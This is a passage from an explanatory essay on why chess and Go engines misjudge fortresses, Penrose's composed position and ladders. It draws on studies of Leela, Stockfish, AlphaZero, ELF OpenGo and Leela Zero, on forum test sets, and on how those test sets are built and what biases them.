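Guid and Bratko suspected that Monte Carlo tree search might recognise fortresses, but had no proof. Leela uses this search, and its training could also help. If a fortress holds in self-play, training moves the value output towards a draw, even though one side is still ahead in material. In principle, the network can learn that such positions are drawn, which counting material could never show.

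On 8 April 2025, Leela used a fortress to save a game against Stockfish. McShane, a grandmaster who writes about chess for *The Spectator*, reports that Stockfish scored the position before move 47 as essentially a certain win for White. White had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, was attacking Black's king, and was about to win another pawn. Leela, whose score was less extreme, gave up its queen with 47...Qxf5 48.exf5 and then played 48...Bf6.

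White's queen and rooks then had no square through which to enter Black's position. Stockfish rearranged them over the next 32 moves, while Leela brought its king to d8 and its knight to f8. Stockfish finally gave up material to break in, with 83.Rxe5 Rxe5 84.Rxe5 Bxe5, and pushed its f-pawn to f7, but Black's bishop and king still covered every entry square. Jouni posted the game record on a computer chess forum in *Nice queen sacrifice from Lc0*. The engines had 30 minutes each plus five seconds a move, and the game was adjudicated a draw after 132 moves.

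If the fortress holds against best play, as 85 moves of failed attempts suggest, the position before the sacrifice was already a draw, and Stockfish was wrong to evaluate it as a near-certain win. Stockfish had reached that position by its own moves in a tournament game. It is unclear how much time pressure contributed to Rybka's blitz loss to Nakamura, but Stockfish's error is much harder to attribute to time pressure because the time control allowed very deep searches.

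Leela's judgment is less clear from the game, since a losing side may give up its queen because every other move looks worse. A similar game offers better evidence because researchers published the network's output. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, examined a position from an earlier computer tournament game in which Leela had built a fortress from a lost position and drawn with Stockfish. They gave the position to their largest network, which has 243 million parameters, and used no search.

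Leela's network gave the only drawing move, Kg7, a probability of 92.8%. It estimated a 76.3% chance of a draw, a 2.2% chance that Leela would win and a 21.5% chance that it would lose. Stockfish scored the same position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers equate +3 with a winning chance of more than 99%.

This is nearly the reverse of Plaskett's puzzle, which Stockfish solved and Leela did not. Here a single evaluation by a large network was more accurate than a search of 11 billion positions. The network was still far from sure, since it gave a decisive result a probability of more than one fifth.

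The network's developers also chose this position to illustrate its strengths. They did test an altered position for a different motif, a trapped rook. In the original position, the network assigned its highest move probability, 37%, to a pawn push that shut in White's rook. When the researchers removed the white pawn on b2 that made the trap work, the probability fell to 4.76%. A matching test for the fortress would open one entry square and check whether the network still predicts a draw. Without that test, we can't tell whether the network responded to the closed entry squares or to some other feature of positions that tend to end in draws.

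Newer network designs are one reason to expect progress on fortresses. AlphaZero, like the Go engines, used convolution. Leela's newer networks are transformers, which let every square draw on information from every other square in a single step. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) also let the strength of these connections depend on the whole position, because distant squares affect each other less when the pawns are locked. The new design made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger and led to tournament wins over Stockfish. Those gains come from games of all kinds, so they don't measure how well Leela judges fortresses.

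Such disagreements seem to be uncommon at the top level. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that very large differences between the two engines' scores had become quite rare in recent finals of another major computer tournament. Stockfish won 35 games, lost 18 and drew 47 in the Season 27 final. Two of the games ended in fortresses with a rook against a queen, and according to the summary, Stockfish's score showed a win in one of them for a while.

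### Tests on sets of fortresses

The grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested Leela more systematically in 2021. He collected fortresses, changed them by adding or removing pieces, and ran several of Leela's networks on the resulting positions. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) summarises his finding that even after a million playouts, the best network did not solve every position.

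Leela failed in two ways. In many positions, it did not explore the correct move enough. It did better when Steingrimsson considered several of its top moves instead of only the first, and guided it through the stages of the solution, which suggests that the problem lay in its policy and how it distributed its search effort. In other positions, Leela chose the correct move but misjudged the result, much as the programs of the 1990s did in the 1929 study, and exploring the first move more can't fix that error. Steingrimsson concluded that Leela had trouble generalising to such positions, and suggested that a group of differently trained networks might solve more of them.

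Zahavy and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, followed up that suggestion with AlphaZero. One of their test sets has 53 positions, including fortresses from Guid and Bratko's work, blocked positions that the team composed, and variants of Penrose's position. Some variants differ only in useless material. In one group, White has one, four or nine bishops, all on light squares, and Black draws every time by moving the king back and forth, because the bishops cannot attack the key dark square.

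After searching each position, a program had to give a value within 0.25 of the correct result, where a loss counts as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1. The researchers gave the conventional engines two or twenty minutes per position, on 16 threads. AlphaZero got one million or 100 million playouts, which took about as long.

| Program | Shorter search | Longer search |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% |
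| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5% | 58.5% |
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% |

Stockfish 8, which still used hand-written evaluation rules, gained almost nothing from ten times as much time. AlphaZero gained about four percentage points from a hundred times as many playouts. Stockfish 15 gained fourteen, so its search eventually corrected a fair number of these errors. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses, had a large lead over Stockfish 15 after two minutes, but the lead nearly vanished after twenty, so the added code mostly saved time on this set.

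At least 38 of the 53 positions are draws, so a program that called every position a draw would score at least 72%, more than any engine in the table, without recognising a single fortress. The test shows that the engines often give material too much weight. To show that a program recognises fortresses, the test would need many more positions in which a small change lets the attacker break through.

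A training experiment in the same study bears on whether the network lacked a concept or had simply never seen such positions. Zahavy and colleagues used a version of AlphaZero with less training, which solved only 3.6% of the set. When they started half of its self-play games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, it solved 96.2%. The network could therefore produce the right values after training on the positions themselves.

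The researchers then tested AlphaZero on positions held out of its training. It solved 15 of 17 positions chosen at random, but it had trained on close variants of them. When the researchers instead held out Penrose's best-known position and all its variants, it solved 2 of 17. Fifteen of those 17 are draws, so AlphaZero had not carried over even a tendency to expect a draw, let alone a general idea of a fortress. The experiment is small and uses one training method, but it suggests that the network had learned particular families of blocked positions.

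These tests predate the current engines. Stockfish has long had no dedicated fortress detector. According to a comment on *generalisation isn't actually that important*, this is because the benefit never justified the added complexity. Stockfish's developers say that version 18, released in January 2026, evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, thanks partly to a technique called correction history. When the search shows that the evaluator has misjudged a pattern, the engine adjusts its scores for similar positions it meets later.

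That could help with a fortress, because a single line that runs into a draw can lower the scores of many related positions, but some line must reach the draw first. Stockfish's release note reports a gain of up to 46 Elo points over version 17 but gives no results on a set of fortresses. Version 19 added network inputs for pairs of pawns, which might help it judge locked pawn structures, though Stockfish's developers credit them only with a general gain in strength. Testing both versions on Steingrimsson's altered fortresses, with equal numbers of positions that hold and positions that don't, would show how much of the old weakness remains.

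## Penrose's position and other positions composed to defeat engines

In March 2017 the new Penrose Institute published a chess position and invited the public to solve it. Its founder, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, had composed the position to be easy for people and hard for computers. White has only a king and four pawns. Black is ahead by a queen, two rooks, three bishops and a pawn, worth about 29 pawns on the scale taught to beginners. The solver has to keep White from losing.

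Black's king is on a6, the queen on a5, the rooks on a4 and b5, and the pawns on a7, b6, c5, b4 and a3. None of them can move. White's pawns on a2, b3 and c4 block Black's pawns, and the pawn on c6 guards b7, the king's only way out. Only Black's three bishops can move, and they are all on dark squares, so they can never capture White's pawns, which are all on light squares. White's king starts on e2, also a light square, and can keep moving diagonally between light squares, where no bishop can check it. White only has to avoid capturing a rook, which would free the queen, or advancing the c6 pawn, which would free the king. A person can therefore prove that the position is a fortress without calculating any variations.

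Engines of the time scored Penrose's position as an easy win for Black. Frederic Friedel, who had set traps for chess computers in the 1980s, replied to the Penrose Institute on ChessBase (2017). His old copy of Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead, and a colleague's Houdini 5 gave 24.91 at a depth of 34 plies. Doggers reports in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* that Stockfish 8 still had Black 28 pawns ahead after five minutes. All three scores are close to a simple count of the material.

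### What the Institute claimed

Penrose is known for the view that no algorithm can reproduce some element of human thought, as Helen Joyce explained in her interview with him for the mathematics magazine *Plus*. He told The Telegraph that the mind does things the most powerful supercomputers cannot, and that quantum effects in the brain might be involved, an idea he called controversial. The Institute planned to scan the brains of the fastest solvers to look for the origin of their insight.

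The chess position was meant as an example. Futility Closet's *black and white 256* (2020) quotes James Tagg, the Institute's co-founder, as saying that the puzzle requires "far too many" calculations for today's supercomputers. According to the Institute, this is because the three bishops' possible moves multiply until the search exceeds all the computing power on Earth.

Many lines of play from Penrose's position lead to the same positions, so Best (2017), in *A chess problem solvable by intuition but not by computers*, counted positions instead of lines. If White never moves a pawn, each of Black's three bishops has at most 26 squares or may have been captured, and White's king has about 28 squares. That gives 27 × 26 × 25 × 28 = 491,400 positions. The true number is smaller, because swapping two identical bishops changes nothing. A program written for the purpose could examine all of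 them and confirm that Black never makes progress.

An ordinary engine can visit that many positions in well under a second and still not find the draw, because it counts Black's extra pieces at the end of every line. Proving the draw requires a different calculation, which works backwards from the positions where Black has broken through. Endgame tablebases work this way. The engines' failure therefore shows a limit of one method of searching and scoring, not of computation in general. A programmer could also code the human argument, which is a short series of checks on which pieces can move and on which colour.

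Friedel also objected that the position is a poor test of play. He expected engines to hold the draw as White despite giving the wrong score. Even a shallow search should show that capturing a rook loses quickly, although it reduces the material deficit. Friedel had not tried this with older engines, and he asked readers to check whether any would take the rook. He thought the Institute's hint that White might win was far-fetched. In his sample line, Black has to move all three bishops out of the way while White's king advances to support the c6 pawn.

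He preferred a study he had published in 1992. Engines score White as eight pawns down, but White can draw, and the only way is to give up still more material. Because their score is wrong, engines playing White choose another move and lose.

### Removing the bishops

Fritz 13 found the draw within seconds when Friedel removed two of the three bishops, but not in a reasonable time when he removed only one. Another poster in the thread where Best made his count reported the same pattern with the engine Hiarcs 8 on a mid-2000s laptop.

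With one bishop left, Black is still about 23 pawns ahead. An evaluator that counts material would score this as a clear win for Black, so Fritz's 0.00 must have come from its search. Best's method gives 491,400 positions with three bishops, 19,656 with two and 756 with one. The search probably keeps returning to the same few hundred positions, and engines normally score a repeated position as a draw. Fritz could therefore reach the right score without a general way to recognize blocked positions.

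Zahavy and colleagues collected more variants for the test set of blocked positions described above and commented on how a web version of Stockfish scored them. The table gives Black's advantage in pawns, using the beginner's scale.

| Black's pieces and added pawns | Black's advantage | Stockfish's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop | 23 | draw (correct) |
| Queen, two rooks, two bishops | 26 | wrong |
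| Queen, two rooks, one bishop, three more pawns | 26 | draw (correct) |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop, four more pawns | 27 | wrong |
| Three rooks, one bishop | 19 | draw (correct) |
| Three rooks, two bishops | 22 | wrong |

The researchers suggest that engines get confused once the material advantage passes some threshold. A threshold in material alone doesn't fit the table, because Stockfish judged one position correctly with Black 26 pawns ahead and misjudged another with Black 22 ahead. The number of free bishops predicts the result better, which again suggests that the problem lies in the search. The fourth extra pawn is harder to explain, although every pawn move or capture restarts the 50-move count, which can delay the draw. The evidence is also informal, since the researchers did not run Stockfish at full strength and their comments give neither scores nor search times.

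Some of their other variants test whether an engine can recognise when a blockade fails. In another position by Penrose, the black king is shut in on a8 behind its own pieces. Removing the bishop on c8 lets the king escape, and Black wins. In one variant of the famous position, White has a bishop and can force mate in five moves with a pawn push, but Stockfish scored it as winning for Black.

### Collections of hard positions

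Computer chess enthusiasts had collected such positions for years. In *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand*, Copeland sorted examples into ten types: closed positions, fortresses, breakthroughs, long-term plans, prophylaxis (preventing the opponent's plan), the horizon effect, zugzwang (having to move when every move does harm), "mad" pieces (which a player tries to force the opponent to capture), trapped pieces and pinned pieces. He included a position if a strong human could grasp the key idea quickly but an engine had to search very deeply. He took many from two of the enthusiasts' collections and warned that results would vary with the engine and the search depth.

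These types describe what happens on the board, and positions of the same type can defeat engines for different reasons. Copeland's example of zugzwang comes from a game between the engines Stoofvlees and Stockfish, in which only Stoofvlees detected it in advance. His examples of the horizon effect include Kasparov's missed draw against Deep Blue and a 2004 world championship game in which Vladimir Kramnik had relied on an engine's shallow analysis. Copeland notes that modern engines immediately evaluate both positions correctly.

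He also wrote that engines are still baffled by a bishop sacrifice on h3 that Alexei Shirov played in 1998. The Hard TalkChess set, one of Copeland's sources, almost certainly includes the same position. In a test published a year before he wrote this, a version of Stockfish called Bluefish found the move in one second on a fast machine.

Vincent Lejeune compiled the Hard TalkChess set of 213 positions for a computer chess forum. In *Hard-Talkchess-2020 set, final release*, Lejeune (2020) gave engines 30 minutes per position on one processor core and counted the listed moves they found. Stockfish 7 found 76, Stockfish 9 found 130 and Stockfish 11 found 141. All three versions used hand-written evaluation rules, so the score nearly doubled before Stockfish had a neural network.

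More computing power helped too. Dann Corbit, another forum member, ran Bluefish on 32 threads. It solved 177 positions with one minute each and 191 with five minutes. He then ran it on 63 threads for up to two hours on eleven especially hard positions, and it solved three. The solution to one of those was a knight move that no engine had found in Lejeune's tests. Bluefish settled on it after about 66 minutes.

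Lejeune described two of the eight remaining positions as pure tactics and a third as a trapped queen. Sting, a version of Stockfish, was the only engine he credited with solving two others, which involved fortresses and a trapped piece. But Sting solved 119 positions in the whole set, fewer than Stockfish 9.

Later test sets show similar differences between specialised engines and ordinary Stockfish. Martan, in *New test set 'pure'*, reports that Crystal, the version of Stockfish with fortress detection, solved 111 of 138 positions at 15 seconds each, while a development version of Stockfish solved 78. Crystal also discards fewer moves early in its search, so its advantage may not come from better evaluation.

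### How selection distorts the results

A collection of positions that engines fail doesn't show how often engines fail in games. It also exaggerates the weakness of whichever engine the compiler used to select them. Suppose an engine has a 90% chance of solving any position in a given run, and a compiler tries it on 1,000 positions and keeps the 100 or so that it misses. On a second run, the same engine will solve about 90 of those, so it will seem to have improved greatly even though it hasn't changed.

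Chance affects these scores. Lejeune's review of his own set, *Questionable positions in the Hard-Talkchess-2020 set*, marked several positions that engines sometimes solve by luck. In one of them, many moves score 0.00 at low depth, and the engine may happen to choose the right one. He averaged several runs in later tests. When Karger presented a newer set in *CCET* (2025), another forum member likewise objected that even repeated runs of one engine differ widely.

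Some of the listed answers are also doubtful. In position 26 of the Hard TalkChess set, the listed answer is a knight move to f4. In Corbit's one-minute test, Bluefish played a knight to c5 instead, which counted as a failure. Lejeune later ran another version of Stockfish on the position for nine hours, and it scored the move to c5 at +2.52 and the listed move at +1.80. Corbit guessed that about 15% of the positions have reasonable alternatives.

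In 2021 Lejeune removed the positions he considered bad, too easy or too hard, which left 128. Removing the easiest positions makes engines look weaker, while removing the hardest may discard the errors that engines still make after any practical amount of search.

Using an engine to check the answers creates a further problem, because it can hide that engine's own blind spots. This is clearest in a set that Zahavy and colleagues built from puzzles on the chess site Lichess. They started with the 20,000 puzzles that had the highest difficulty ratings and kept 560 that Stockfish 15 failed to solve with a very short search, limited to 10,000 positions. With 20 minutes a move, Stockfish 15 solved 99.9% of them. The researchers note that this is unsurprising, because Lichess had used Stockfish to check the solutions. If Stockfish got a puzzle wrong at every depth, such a set would either give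 the wrong answer or leave the puzzle out.

Penrose's position avoids that problem because a person can prove the result. The same is true of many of the 53 positions in the researchers' Penrose set, where the task is to give the correct result rather than the best move. Increasing Stockfish 8's time from two to 20 minutes raised its score on the Hard TalkChess puzzles from 56.7% to 73.9%, but raised its score on the Penrose set by less than two percentage points. Most of the forum's positions seem to need more search, while more search seems to help little with many of the blocked positions.

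Most collections also lack control positions. If the right answer is nearly always a surprising sacrifice, an engine that favours sacrifices will do well even if it can't tell good ones from bad. Bluefish solved 159 of the TalkChess positions with normal settings and 181 with a setting for tactics. A forum member said that a similar option in a related engine widens the search and helps with analysis but lowers the engine's rating in very fast games.

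### Training AlphaZero on the puzzles

Zahavy and colleagues changed AlphaZero's training to find out why it failed such puzzles. They used the Penrose set and a Challenge set of puzzles that require the correct move at every step, including Plaskett's puzzle and the game in which Petrosian took Hazai's queen. They trained AlphaZero in a "fast configuration" that takes less than a day, and gave it one million playouts for each test position.

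After starting half of AlphaZero's self-play games from the puzzle positions, the researchers added three changes one after another. First, they started some games from later stages of the Challenge puzzles, so that AlphaZero could practise the end of a solution before it had found the beginning. Next, they had it choose the first 15 moves of each game at random, in proportion to how much it had searched each move, so that it tried more alternatives. Finally, they started some games with the 50-move count already well advanced. A draw then came after as few as 20 plies instead of 100, which made it easier for AlphaZero to learn that a blocked position is drawn.

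| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half of games start from puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Later stages of solutions added | 88.23% | 96.23% |
| More varied moves added | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Advanced 50-move counts added | 94.11% | 100% |

The training taught the network to distinguish drawing moves from losing ones, not just to expect a draw. In Penrose's position, the original network gave the legal moves roughly equal probabilities, even though the pawn moves lose. After a search, AlphaZero scored the position as lost. Even without a search, the retrained network evaluated the position as a draw after the correct king moves and as a loss after the wrong moves.

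The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers say the Challenge set has 15 puzzles, but no whole number of puzzles out of 15 gives 11.76%. Two out of 17 does, and the other Challenge percentages in the table also fit 17. Other results in the study fit 15, so the researchers may have used two versions of the set. Similarly, 3.64% is two out of 55, not 53.

A larger discrepancy is in AlphaZero's starting score on the Penrose set. The score is 3.64% here but 40.9% for the shorter search above, though both come from the same fast configuration and a million playouts. The researchers do not explain the difference. They mention two tolerances for a correct value, 0.25 and 0.1, and the lower score could come from using the stricter one. If 40.9% is the better baseline, training on the puzzles still more than doubled the score, but AlphaZero was much less weak on these positions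 to begin with.

### A team of different players

Training on the test positions isn't a practical remedy, because nobody can list every unusual position in advance. Zahavy and colleagues therefore also trained a team called AZ<sub>db</sub>, without giving it the puzzles. The team is one network that plays as up to ten players, with an extra input that selects the player. Every player is rewarded for winning, and all but one are also rewarded for playing differently from their teammates.

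To measure the difference, the researchers record how often each player has each piece on each square, and write this as a list of numbers *ψ*. Player *i* compares itself with its most similar teammate, *j*. In a position whose pieces are described by the list *φ*, the extra reward is

$$r = \left(1-\left(\frac{d}{\ell}\right)^3\right)\,\varphi\cdot(\psi_i-\psi_j)$$

Here *d* is the distance between *ψ<sub>i</sub>* and *ψ<sub>j</sub>*, and *ℓ* is the distance the researchers want. The product on the right is large when the pieces stand on squares that player *i* uses more often than player *j*. The reward pushes the two players apart when they are closer than *ℓ*, falls to zero at *ℓ*, and pulls them back together beyond it. This keeps players from becoming so unusual that they play badly.

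The table shows results for longer training and 100 million playouts, with Stockfish 15 at 20 minutes a move for comparison. "Chosen answer" means a fixed rule used the search statistics to pick one player's answer. "Any player" counts a puzzle as solved if at least one player solved it.

| Puzzle set | Stockfish 15 | AlphaZero | Team, chosen answer | Team, any player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 51.3% | 30.0% | 42.2% | 53.3% |
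| Penrose | 56.6% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| Hard TalkChess | 87.6% | 66.0% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Lichess | 99.9% | 93.7% | 97.8% | 98.6% |

The team did better than AlphaZero on all four sets, and some players solved Penrose positions without having trained on them. When a suitable player was chosen for each opening, the team was also about 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero in games.

On the blocked positions in the Penrose set, however, the chosen answers solved only 4.4 percentage points more than AlphaZero did, or about two positions. Choosing among players didn't help there, since the player without the extra reward scored 50.3% alone. Its advantage over AlphaZero may come from training with different teammates, but the researchers trained only one team at this size.

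In the "any player" column, the team also gets several attempts, each with its own search. This matters especially on the Penrose set, where any value between 0.25 and 0.75 counts as a draw. If the players' values vary enough, one player's value may fall in that range without that player judging the position any better. To check whether extra attempts explained the gain on the Lichess puzzles, the researchers let the best single player search several times. The team of different players still solved more.

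### What the weak transfer leaves open

Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the puzzles were hard because self-play had not produced similar positions and AlphaZero did not explore the right moves enough, both familiar problems. They see no barrier in principle, because ordinary trial and error produced the correct values. This is a strong reply to Penrose's claim about computers, since it shows that a computer can evaluate his position correctly, even if AlphaZero fails to after normal training.

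Unfamiliarity is less satisfactory as a complete explanation. AlphaZero solved 15 of 17 held-out positions after training on close variants, but only two of 17 when the researchers held out Penrose's famous position and all its variants. The study's main text describes the second test as training on one Penrose position and testing on the other, but according to the appendix, AlphaZero trained on all 36 remaining positions, including the one with the king on a8, its variants, and fortresses from other sources. It therefore had plenty of practice with blocked positions, but little of that practice carried over to the held-out ones.

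Thirty-six positions may be too few for the network to learn a general rule. A network that plays thousands of games from each position can learn each result separately, and nothing in the training rewards it for finding the argument the positions share. The positions also look very different from one another. In one, the side with the trapped pieces has its king on a8, and in another it has its king on a6. Some of the composed positions contain more bishops than a game could normally produce. A larger and more varied set might have led the network to a general rule, or it might only have led it to learn more special cases.

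The experiment therefore shows that the network can represent the right answers, but it does not show that lack of exposure to blocked positions was the only reason it failed. Most people who solve Penrose's puzzle have never seen a position with three dark-squared bishops either.

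## Ladders in early Leela Zero

Ladders are forced diagonal chases in Go. Unlike Penrose's position, which has three dark-squared bishops, they come up in ordinary games, and beginners learn to judge them early. Engines that could beat professionals still misjudged them. The best evidence comes from Leela Zero, a volunteer project to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, because players could run networks from different stages of its training on the same positions.

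### How a ladder works

The diagram shows a corner of a Go board. O is a white stone, X is a black stone and dots are empty points. White plays the odd-numbered moves and Black the even-numbered ones.

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  . . . . . . a .
6  . . . 7 . . . .
5  . . 3 6 8 . . .
4  . O 2 4 5 . . .
3  . O X 1 . . . .
2  . . O . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G H
```

The black stone on C3 has two liberties (adjacent empty points), C4 and D3. White's move 1 takes D3, which puts the stone in atari (one liberty left). Black extends to C4 and again has two liberties, C5 and D4. White takes C5, Black extends to D4, and the pattern continues up the board. Each of Black's moves gains just enough liberties to survive for one more turn.

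White has to attack from the correct side. If White played move 3 at D4 instead, Black would extend to C5 and have three liberties, too many for another atari. The rule is to leave Black an escape point that touches a white stone already on the board. A beginner who knows this rule can apply it at each move until the chase reaches the edge, where Black runs out of liberties and loses every stone in the ladder.

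If Black has a stone at *a*, the moves continue as before until Black's move 14, at F7, connects to that stone and gives the group three liberties. White can no longer capture the group and has a row of weak stones to defend. Black can then play E3, for example, which puts the stones on D3 and E4 in atari at the same time. Go players call the stone at *a* a ladder breaker. A ladder "works" if White captures the group and is "broken" if Black escapes.

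Both players need to know whether a ladder works before they play it out. A defender who runs from a working ladder loses more stones with every move, and an attacker who chases in a broken one ruins their own position. The stones where the chase begins look the same in both cases.

A ladder that crosses the whole board can take about 60 moves to read, but this is easier for a person than it sounds because the moves are forced and the shape repeats. In August 2018, MikeKyle started a discussion of the engines' problem with ladders, *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, on the Go forum Life in 19x19. John Fairbairn replied that people don't read out most ladders. He said they apply a "rule of six", looking for stones in a band six points wide along the ladder's path. Uberdude, a 4-dan amateur, answered that he didn't know or use the rule.

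An engine's search has to follow a ladder move by move. Reaching the end of a 60-move ladder takes at least 60 playouts on that line, and more if the search also tries other moves. If the ladder begins several moves into a variation, the search may never use that many playouts on it.

### Late learning and early complaints

The first versions of AlphaGo received information about ladders as input. DeepMind removed it for AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the stones and had to learn everything else from self-play. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the program quickly learned concepts such as capturing races, life and death, and the endgame. To their surprise, it understood ladders only much later in training, although people learn them early.

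Leela Zero's developers followed the same design. In January 2018, forum member Uberdude pointed in *Leela Zero Stuck* to an online game in which Leela Zero had trouble with a ladder against a human. He also noticed that one of Leela Zero's "ladder breakers" did not break the ladder. The networks seemed to have learned to treat any stone placed against another stone on the ladder's diagonal as a breaker, without checking whether it worked. Another member, moha, replied that the ladder was only about eight spaces long, just within the range of the small network then in use, but that the breaker's consequences probably lay beyond that range.

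Bill Spight suggested that self-play was part of the cause. If neither player can tell whether a ladder works, they may never play it out, so neither learns the result. Another member, kwhyte, predicted that the network would first learn to treat unclear ladders as working. He thought that running from a long ladder that works is a much worse mistake than chasing in a broken one, so training would correct the worse mistake sooner.

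Later reports fit his prediction for Leela Zero but not for every engine. In the August discussion, moha wrote that Leela Zero reportedly treated ladders as good for the attacker, while ELF OpenGo, Facebook's engine of the same type, reportedly avoided starting them. He pointed out that a bias towards ladders may do little harm in an engine that searches, because the policy only has to propose the ladder and the search can then check whether it works. But this helps only with ladders at or near the current position, because those deeper in the tree get too few playouts.

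Another participant, chut, wrote that a common corner invasion made it very easy to lead Leela Zero into a bad ladder. He gave no games or success rate, but if he was right, opponents could exploit the weakness from the normal starting position, as they could with Rybka's trouble with blocked positions. A player in the *Leela Zero progress thread* on another forum thought the engine was mostly superhuman, but said that ladders still sometimes ruined games even with 40-block networks, the largest it used.

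### What the ELF OpenGo team measured

The forum reports involve single games, while *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) measured the problem on a set of positions. The researchers had rebuilt AlphaZero for Go at Facebook, using 2,000 graphics processors and 20 million self-play games. An early version won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. In some of those games, its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, which the researchers attribute to weaknesses such as ladders, but the professionals could not keep the advantage.

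The researchers built a test set from 100 games with ladders that this early version had played on a server for Go programs. They took the decisive position from each game and added its rotations and mirror images. They then trained a new network from scratch and counted how often it made ladder mistakes at different stages of training.

The mistake rate generally fell while the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, stayed the same. It rose when the researchers lowered the learning rate, and then fell again. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 playouts per move generally reduced mistakes, but the engine still made them at both settings late in training.

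Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorise particular situations instead. In an article for a wider audience, Facebook AI Research (2019) wrote that the network probably learns ladders by brute force and needs extra training for each extra length. Tian's slide presentation, *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, outlined how this could happen. An engine runs from a long ladder and loses, later runs from a shorter one and loses, and finally doesn't run at all. It learns this slowly because only one long sequence of moves is correct.

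The article also attributes the problem partly to the search. A long sequence of correct moves can have a low probability even if each move has a high one. At 90% per move, the chance of choosing 30 correct moves in a row is about 4%, and for 60 moves it is about 0.2%. This calculation overstates the difficulty, because the search returns to moves that have scored well instead of choosing each move independently at random, so it can gradually extend the right line. But it still uses playouts on the alternatives at each step.

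The experiment supports the claim that ladders remained a weakness, but it provides less evidence about the cause. The researchers selected games with ladders, so the mistake rate doesn't show how often the engine went wrong in normal play. They also didn't compare ladders of different lengths, which would have tested the brute-force explanation directly.

In the slides, Tian answers "No" to the question of whether the team had solved ladders. According to Tian, the engine stayed strong because it played other moves that avoided such situations. An engine that avoids a tactic it can't judge can still win nearly all its games, so the weakness is hard to detect from results against other engines.

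In the thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, Uberdude compared ELF's two released networks by loading them into Leela Zero and trying a position from a professional game. The first network favored running from a ladder that worked, which is the mistake to expect from an engine that evaluates ladders as if they fail. The second briefly preferred the same move but usually rejected it after a few thousand playouts. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites ELF's ladders as an example of the imperfections AlphaZero-style training leaves, but it relies on the 2019 result, which isn't evidence about newer engines.

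### Seven networks and four positions

The most informative test is in *How LZ reads out ladders*, by xela, a forum member and 3-dan amateur who had modified Leela Zero to record what its search examined. In March 2020, xela ran seven Leela Zero networks on four positions, with 2,000 playouts each. The networks had between 5 and 40 blocks (groups of layers).

All the positions came from the same opening pattern in the lower left corner of a full-size board. White can start a ladder by playing G4, which puts a black stone on F4 in atari. In the first position, the ladder works and White has to play G4. In the second, White has just played G4, and running to F5 would be a bad mistake for Black. In the third, the ladder is broken, mainly by a black stone on Q16 near the opposite corner, so G4 is a mistake and White should play elsewhere. In the fourth, White has made that mistake and Black has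 to run.

The table compares the two positions where White decides whether to start the ladder. The policy is the probability the network assigned to G4 before any search.

| Network | Blocks | Policy for G4, ladder works | Move chosen | Policy for G4, ladder broken | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | C3 (wrong) | 29% | C3 (acceptable) |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | G4 (right) | 57% | C3 (acceptable) |
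| 91 | 6 | 53% | G4 (right) | 54% | C6 (acceptable) |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | G4 (right) | 47% | G4 (wrong) |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | G4 (right) | 93% | G4 (wrong) |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | G4 (right) | 82% | G4 (wrong) |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | G4 (right) | 3% | H3 (best) |

Leela Zero's networks learned to start ladders before they learned to distinguish working ladders from broken ones. With a working ladder, the policy for the correct move, G4, rises from 28% to 97% over the course of training. In the first six networks, the policy for G4 is nearly the same when the ladder is broken. Network 157 gave G4 a much higher probability than network 57 did, but it was no better at distinguishing the two cases. Network 258 was the only one that gave clearly different policies for them.

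Network 45 chose C3 both times, so its acceptable answer to the broken ladder doesn't show that it could judge ladders. Networks 116, 157 and 173 chose G4 both times. Only networks 57, 91 and 258 got both positions right. Networks 57 and 91 needed search to reject the broken ladder, while network 258's policy rejected it before any search.

### Why more search did not always help

Network 45 had already learned from about 1.5 million self-play games and could challenge good amateurs. In the working ladder, its policy's first choice was G4, but the search moved away from it. Many of the lines it examined gave atari from the wrong side, which lets Black escape, and this lowered G4's average score. At playout 236, the search reached a position where the ladder had run most of the way across the board. The network scored that position as 47% for White, up from 37% at the start, but the search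 did not return to that line, so the better score had little effect.

When xela ran the search for a million playouts, it used 967,909 of them on C3 and only 13,831 on G4. White's estimated win rates after the two moves were close, at 37.5% and 35.4%. A million playouts were enough to read the ladder to its end hundreds of times, but the search used nearly all of them on C3 and averaged bad lines with good ones.

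Searches with networks 57 and 91 followed the whole ladder and explored fewer irrelevant moves, but the search was hardly necessary because both networks scored G4 above every other move from the first playout. Network 91's evaluations were less reliable during the ladder. Near the end of the working ladder, just before White's deciding move, it still gave Black a 69% chance of winning, then gave White 100.0% after that move. Search could correct this error because it played out the moves, and even a small network could evaluate the resulting position correctly.

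The 10-, 15- and 20-block networks failed on the broken ladder for a different reason. After G4, network 116 gave Black's escape at F5 a policy of 6%, compared with 40% and 31% for invasions in two other corners. The escape received 34 playouts. Counting from G4, the ladder meets the black stone on Q16 at move 42, so 34 playouts could not have reached it even if each had read one move further along the ladder.

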